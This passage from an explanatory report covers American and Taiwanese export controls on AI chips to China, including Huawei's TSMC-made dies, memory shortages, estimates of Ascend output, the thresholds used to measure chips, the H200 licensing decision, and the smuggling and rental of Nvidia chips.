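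The 2020 rule applied when the seller knew that the chips were going to Huawei. A foundry sees the design and the company that places the order, but it cannot directly see where the finished dies go. TSMC could therefore have caught the diversion of Sophgo's order only by asking why a small designer wanted so many very large AI dies.

Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts the number at over 2.9 million, and the analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, and CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 per cent survived the final packaging. On these figures, Huawei had enough dies for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million finished 910Cs. A later teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC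 replied that they were the same type as in 2024 and that it had since stopped making them.

The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and opened an inquiry into TSMC. Reuters' sources spoke of a possible fine of $1 billion or more, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*. American law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers through such sales, so $1 billion would be close to the maximum. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC had already received the fine, but no official announcement appears to support this. In a smaller case, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of illicit sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). That is a quarter of the maximum fine the law allows.

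BIS's Foundry Rule of January 2025 requires a foundry to treat an advanced chip as restricted unless the designer is on an approved list or other checks clear it. CSIS expected this to close the shell-company route, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through intermediaries, but did not document this in detail.

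### Memory becomes the limit

An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies connected by vertical wires. The stacks sit beside the processor, on a base that carries thousands of short connections between the processor and the memory.

Memory speed matters most when a chatbot writes its answer, because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers again for each new word or part of a word. If these numbers take up 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can go through them 40 times a second, while one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can do so only 16 times, however fast their processors are. Operators can serve many users with each reading, but the slower chip is still at a disadvantage.

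SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. Bloomberg had reported the plan in August. Patel and colleagues estimate that China collected 13 million stacks before the deadline, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the final month. Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. CSIS said the delay gave up the advantage of surprise.

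More HBM reached China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe traders who sold it there attached to chips that did not work, and buyers could then remove the memory. They think their reporting stopped that scheme. Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. According to the same analysis, the negotiators did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, which suggests that they too considered memory the tightest limit.

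CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory for computers, is the main Chinese candidate to replace the Korean suppliers. It makes ordinary memory in large quantities, but to make HBM it has to convert production lines and learn to stack the dies without damaging them. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. CXMT had reached only trial production of HBM3E, the type in many of Nvidia's current chips. Huawei was selling AI chips with what it calls its own HBM, but had not said who makes it.

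### How many Ascend chips

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C, and rejected the official figure as far too low. Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Both higher estimates include chips built from TSMC's dies, and Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

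Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's chip output would fall in 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C type. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
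| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecasts differ mainly because of the first row. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the earlier forecast, but Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. It uses this chip for the first stage of answering, when the model processes the user's text and needs a lot of calculation for each byte it fetches. It saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving large models at scale, but in 2026 it went into half of Huawei's AI chips.

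The 950DT figures are the least certain. Huawei scheduled the chip for the last quarter of the year, and 240,000 of them would be hard to make if, as Downing reports, no Chinese company has HBM in volume. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of Epoch AI's total for this model.

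Huawei's expected revenue offers a rough check on these estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. For 1.5 million chips, that averages $8,000 each. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would leave an average of less than $5,000 for each of the others. The assumed price or the number of chips may be too high, or customers may pay in 2027 for chips delivered late in 2026.

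### Against Nvidia

The table compares Huawei's 950DT chip with Nvidia's B300. It also compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 cluster of 910C chips, with an Nvidia rack from the same period. The computing figures for the chips come from Epoch AI, and those for the clusters come from an estimate SemiAnalysis published in April 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The chip figures use 4-bit numbers and the cluster figures use 16-bit numbers, so the chip figures can't be compared with the cluster figures.

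| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Computing power | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory speed | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| **One cluster** | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Electricity use | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

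Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix cluster has two-thirds more computing power than Nvidia's and over three times the memory, but it draws almost four times as much electricity, or 2.3 times as much for each calculation. The extra electricity use is tolerable in a country with plenty of electricity and too few good chips. The number of chips is a bigger problem, because each CloudMatrix uses 384 from a limited supply. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 clusters of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each cluster has 384 chips, together they contain more than half of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis counted for 2025.

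Software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek found that a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of the performance of an H100 when running finished models, but judged it unattractive for training new ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek did optimise its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips. Leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

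Epoch AI accounts for both the number of chips and their power by converting output into the equivalent number of H100s. Huawei's output in 2026 equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's total through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise the 2028 figure only to about 11 per cent. Memory would still be scarce by then, but the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter more than it does now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9.

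Huawei has responded by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The company says this raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. AI chips are much larger and hotter, and Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Much of the equipment for joining the layers is outside the export controls.

### Taiwan's own controls

For years, only the United States restricted Huawei's use of Taiwanese factories. Taiwan added its own restrictions in June 2025, when it put Huawei and SMIC on its list of organisations that can receive strategic goods only with a government permit. TSMC already had to refuse Huawei's orders, so the listing mattered more for Taiwan's many smaller suppliers of chipmaking materials, parts and equipment. It also gave Taiwanese officials a domestic rule to enforce.

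AI chips remain a weak point in Taiwan's export controls. Selling restricted ones to China without permission is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to find some other offence, such as forging documents. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reported that Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its controlled goods. He gave no date. Offenders would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500 or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is little more than the price of two B300 chips, so the prison term is the main deterrent. Kung linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's trade deal with the United States, which lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent.

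### The same dependence in the United States

American chip designers rely on the same factories that Huawei lost access to. TSMC, which had about 90 per cent of advanced contract manufacturing in 2020, makes the processors for nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Most of TSMC's advanced plants are on Taiwan's west coast, facing China, which claims the island as its territory.

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy. Natural gas generates more than two-fifths of its electricity, and the island stores less than two weeks' supply of gas. The factories also need a steady flow of foreign chemicals, gases and spare parts. Data centres abroad would keep running on the chips they have, so the first effect on AI would be a halt to their expansion. Phones, cars and computers would also run short, including in China, because Chinese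 companies such as Xiaomi have phone chips made at TSMC.

TSMC has pledged $165 billion for factories and packaging plants in Arizona. The first factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in a second in 2027, and a third is due to make 2-nanometre and finer chips towards the end of the decade. TSMC introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first, so Arizona will stay at least a generation behind for now. The first Nvidia processors made in Arizona also had to go to Taiwan to be joined to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the United States did not yet have enough capacity for this kind of packaging. Kung wants to raise billions of dollars for American industrial parks that would house the rest of the supply chain.

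Some Taiwanese fear that moving production abroad will weaken their allies' reasons to defend the island. During a blockade, American designers would have to turn to the Arizona plants and the factories of Intel and Samsung, none of which has enough spare capacity to replace Taiwan. They would also have to adapt each design to a new foundry's rules, which usually takes more than a year, and they might get less notice than the four months Huawei had in 2020.

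## American limits on the sale of AI chips

In addition to the rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC, which limit the AI chips China can make, the United States restricts the AI chips China can buy. BIS defines which chips are too powerful to sell by their measurable properties rather than their product names, because a designer can alter a chip slightly and rename it within months. Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the BIS limits.

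### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Most AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying that rate by the bit length gives about the same score for both. If a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts.

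Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. BIS does not count skipped calculations, which leaves about 989 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion such operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368.

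A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round. A company could design a small chip with a TPP of 2,300 and wire seven of them together to match an H100. BIS therefore uses a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Only silicon made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or finer ones counts. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. The H20 uses the same large die with much of it switched off, and its density is only 2.9. If the small chip in the example measured 300 square millimetres, its density would be 7.7. BIS set the current thresholds for data-centre chips in October 2023:

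| What a seller needs for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The small chip would need a licence because its density is above 5.92. The H20 falls outside all four tests. Its TPP is 32 points below the minimum for the third, and its density is 0.3 below the minimum for the fourth.

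Chips for gaming and workstations face only the 4,800 limit on total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded it with a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a slightly slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal when a chatbot writes its answer. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, while the H100 reads 3.35. The H20 was therefore much closer to the H100 at running finished models than their TPP suggests, and in some uses it was faster.

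### Rules and redesigned chips

The first chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. A chip below either limit was not covered, so Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full computing power for AI. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and wrote software that reduced the traffic over the slower links.

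BIS took a year to close this gap. In October 2023 the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and replaced the definition with two simpler categories. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia designed the H20 in response and began selling it in early 2024. Its revenue from China reached $17 billion in the year to January 2025, about 13 per cent of its total.

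In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule to ration AI chips across most of the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The rest, including India, Poland and Switzerland, received national quotas, typically 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the unpublished weights, or stored numbers, of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it.

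In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with other chips with similar memory or link speeds. This addressed a weakness in the earlier limits, which relied on total processing performance (TPP), a measure that doesn't include those speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. The government never published a regulation setting out this arrangement.

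Nvidia also produced a workstation card, the RTX 6000D, with a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes a second. The limit was 1,400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal site JD Supra. The H200 combines the H100's processor with faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's. It is two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest family. Nvidia had also asked to sell chips from Blackwell, the generation in between, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

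The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now decide case by case whether to license chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such chips. The new limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 54,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

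The rule also bars exports that would delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use in the country. The American total counts every delivery since the first, so a chip that has sold well at home for two years starts with a large allowance. Sellers may not sell to military users, and they must give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places.

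An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment. The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not who will use it. For that, BIS depends on statements the seller collects from its customer.

The government collects the 25 per cent payment as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them to the United States and pays the tariff there, and the laboratory tests them before they leave for China. Chips that go directly from Taiwan to China do not benefit from the new policy. Officials still refuse licences for shipments from abroad by default, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

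### What reached China

Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,000, about a quarter. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence data on 19 November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, among the buyers.

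Deliveries lagged behind approvals. In May 2026 about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had started but were very few.

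By then much of the delay came from Beijing. China had agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s, but Chinese firms pulled back after guidance from their government. Officials want companies to buy domestic processors. They also reportedly worry about hidden vulnerabilities, because the tariff arrangement sends every chip through American territory before delivery.

Beijing had already refused other chips that Washington was willing to sell. In 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20, and that September it instructed ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX 6000D, as The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* reported.

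In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips were already in China. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months. A July report said Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, and that officials wanted firms to train models on them and run the finished models on Chinese processors.

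Nvidia's accounts can be used to partly check these figures. Its sales of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If all of them were H200s at an assumed price of $25,000, that would be 96,000 chips. This fits deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies, but not the sources' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which would work out at only $4,000 each. Either most of those chips were unsold or booked in another quarter, or the sources' figure is too high.

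On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier after revelations about his personal relationships. One was with a former executive of a Singaporean company that American authorities are investigating for possible chip smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

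Chinese demand was moving to weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, mainly to run finished models, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* in The Indian Express. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Chinese buyers considered too expensive at $7,000 in September 2025.

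### The case for selling

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on an American company. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another maker's chips takes months of work. Chinese laboratories that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to do that work. If they cannot buy them, they will write software for Huawei's chips and find the chips' faults, and Huawei can later sell the improved product abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's protected home market the strongest argument against the hawks. Kessler made a milder version of the case in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

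Events since 2022 give this argument some support. Huawei has gained market share, and DeepSeek's work with Ascend chips shows that Chinese firms are trying to end their dependence on Nvidia, though they still rely on it for training.

However, American sales policy alone cannot keep the Chinese market open. Beijing had access to 600,000 H200s but let in only a small part of them. It wanted finished models to run mostly on Chinese processors, which would give Huawei a protected market even if Washington approved every licence. For now, limited access to foundries and memory restricts Huawei's output, so a Chinese company that cannot get an H200 will often have no Huawei chip to buy instead, and a sale lost by Nvidia does not automatically go to Huawei. Huawei is more likely to win such sales in the 2030s, when it may have the factories to meet the demand.

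Supporters also say that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This was a serious argument in the year to January 2025, when Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion, more than its research budget of about $13 billion. The argument is much weaker now, because the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, and the company made a profit of $65.3 billion.

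### The case for withholding

Opponents argue that China's AI developers lack chips more than anything else, so each one sold adds directly to what they can do. The approved licences covered 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, and an MI325X has somewhat more, so full delivery would have added the equivalent of at least 879,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the entire 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at the equivalent of 880,000. The 3.4 million chips in the applications would have added almost four times as much computing power as those approved.

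Prices also suggest that the shortage is real. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's import limits contributed to the increase, so the price doesn't measure the effect of the American rules alone.

There is less evidence about military use. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. But the four are also among China's largest consumer companies, and their being on the list does not show how they will use any particular chip.

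A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, bought H200 chips in October although it was on an American export blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The January rule expressly excludes such buyers. This purchase shows that chips can reach a barred institution, but not how often they do or what the institution does with them.

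Opponents of large chip sales to China have the better evidence for the next few years. A large sale would give China more computing power within months, while Beijing is already working to end the dependence on American chips that the sale is supposed to preserve. The opponents' case would weaken if Chinese factories and memory makers caught up, because withholding American chips would then do little harm to Chinese buyers.

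### Limits as a bargaining tool

Critics also object to how the government changed its limits. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, citing national security. It reversed the decision three months later, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of the trade deal on rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision also followed trade negotiations with China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying the decision would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers.

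Critics say that export controls become less effective when a president is willing to trade them away. Chinese negotiators learn that pressure over magnets can win access to chips, so they have reason to keep that pressure available. Companies learn that lobbying can be more profitable than redesigning a chip. Allies have less reason to accept losses from their own controls. The Dutch government, for example, would find it harder to justify a ban on servicing ASML's machines in China if Washington might allow a much more valuable sale there the next month.

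The way officials prepared the H200 rule adds to these doubts. In early 2026 the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes, and an Nvidia lawyer then presented the Chinese companies' position to American agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony. Consulting affected companies is normal in rule-making, but these companies included the buyers whose conduct the conditions were supposed to restrain. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the buyers' changes.

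The payment raises a similar concern, because it gives the government income from licences that it is supposed to judge on security alone. So far the amount is too small to influence the federal budget, since a 25 per cent tariff on sales of $2.4 billion would bring in about $600 million.

There is a reasonable defence of trading the limits away. Hirschman's influence effect depends on being able to offer trade as well as stop it, and the United States needed magnets that it could not quickly make itself. Lifting a limit in return for a good concession is a success if the limit was meant to win concessions, but if it was meant to keep computing power out of Chinese hands, lifting it defeats that purpose whatever the United States gets in return. The administration has claimed both purposes for the same chips, which makes it hard to judge whether the policy is working.

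On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The obvious countermeasure was to reinstate China's suspended controls on rare earths, but an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought Beijing should avoid this because it would wreck the trade truce. After returning from Asia with Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

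Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. A year earlier, congressional leaders dropped the milder GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. That act would have put American buyers first.

### From data centres to military machines

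In its October 2022 rule, BIS justified the chip limits by saying that advanced AI could make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. A year later it added that advanced models can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wants such models to overtake American military power (Federal Register, 2023). These uses depend on data centres. An army that wants a large model to read intercepted messages or compare thousands of battle plans needs many AI chips to train the model, and more to run it for all its users.

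Training a model for a drone that recognises vehicles takes far less computing power. Suppose the drone's developers train a small image model on eight AI chips for five days, or 960 chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, almost 3,000 times as many. A shortage that stopped DeepSeek would hardly delay the drone's developers, who could train the same model in 40 days even with a single chip.

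The computer on board is even further from the limits. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module small enough for a drone, performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore about 400, a twelfth of the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip always needs a licence. BIS also has a lower category for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows, but sellers don't need a licence to supply these to ordinary civilian buyers in China.

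The limits may matter more for machines that have to follow spoken instructions or work in unfamiliar places. Their developers use larger models and train them partly in simulated worlds, which also run on data-centre chips.

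## Smuggled and rented AI chips

Chinese companies barred from buying the best American AI chips have still used them by having them smuggled into China or renting them abroad. Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale to a company in a third country, which then sends the chips on to China without a licence. Export officials call this diversion. Rented chips stay in a foreign data centre, and the customer uses them over the internet. For example, a developer in Shenzhen might log in to Nvidia servers in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

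Diverting chips breaks American law, but renting them was mostly legal until November 2026. The controls covered where a chip was shipped, not who used it, as the investor Stephen Wu explained in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since 2023, but an independent Singaporean company could buy advanced chips without one and rent them to Chinese customers. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*, this business grew while Washington left a gap in its rules. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but took 18 months to replace it.

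### Counting the smuggled chips

In August 2024, New York Times reporters found vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offering to deliver restricted Nvidia chips within two weeks. One businessman said he had moved servers with more than 2,000 of the chips from Hong Kong to the mainland in a $103 million deal, or about $50,000 a chip. China does not consider such sales illegal, according to the investigation, which appeared in Deccan Herald as *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*.

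Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative reporting to count diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimates a higher total, with a median of 660,000, and is 90 per cent confident that it lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power. The bottom of the range is close to the documented count, so the higher figures depend on how much smuggling investigators miss.

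Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials but little reason to hide them from Chinese ones. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

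Researchers can trace far fewer individual sales. The American nonprofit C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia processors that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants give a plausible reason for the shipments, and then to Hong Kong. Shell companies with hidden owners handled the largest share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

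In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of the three is a co-founder of the company. Prosecutors had brought another case in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. These are accusations, and the amounts may change at trial.

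Investigators often depend on insiders. A bill that the Senate passed in 2026 would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $36 million fine like Bosch's, the payment would be $3.6 million to $10.8 million.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. It rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and its customers include Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Investigators are trying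 to establish whether it sent some of the chips to China as well as renting them out.

The US investigation began in 2024. That September an American export official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. Officials worried that someone might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting.

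In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ahead Of Nvidia’s Earnings, US Confirms Megaspeed On ‘No-Sell’ List*.

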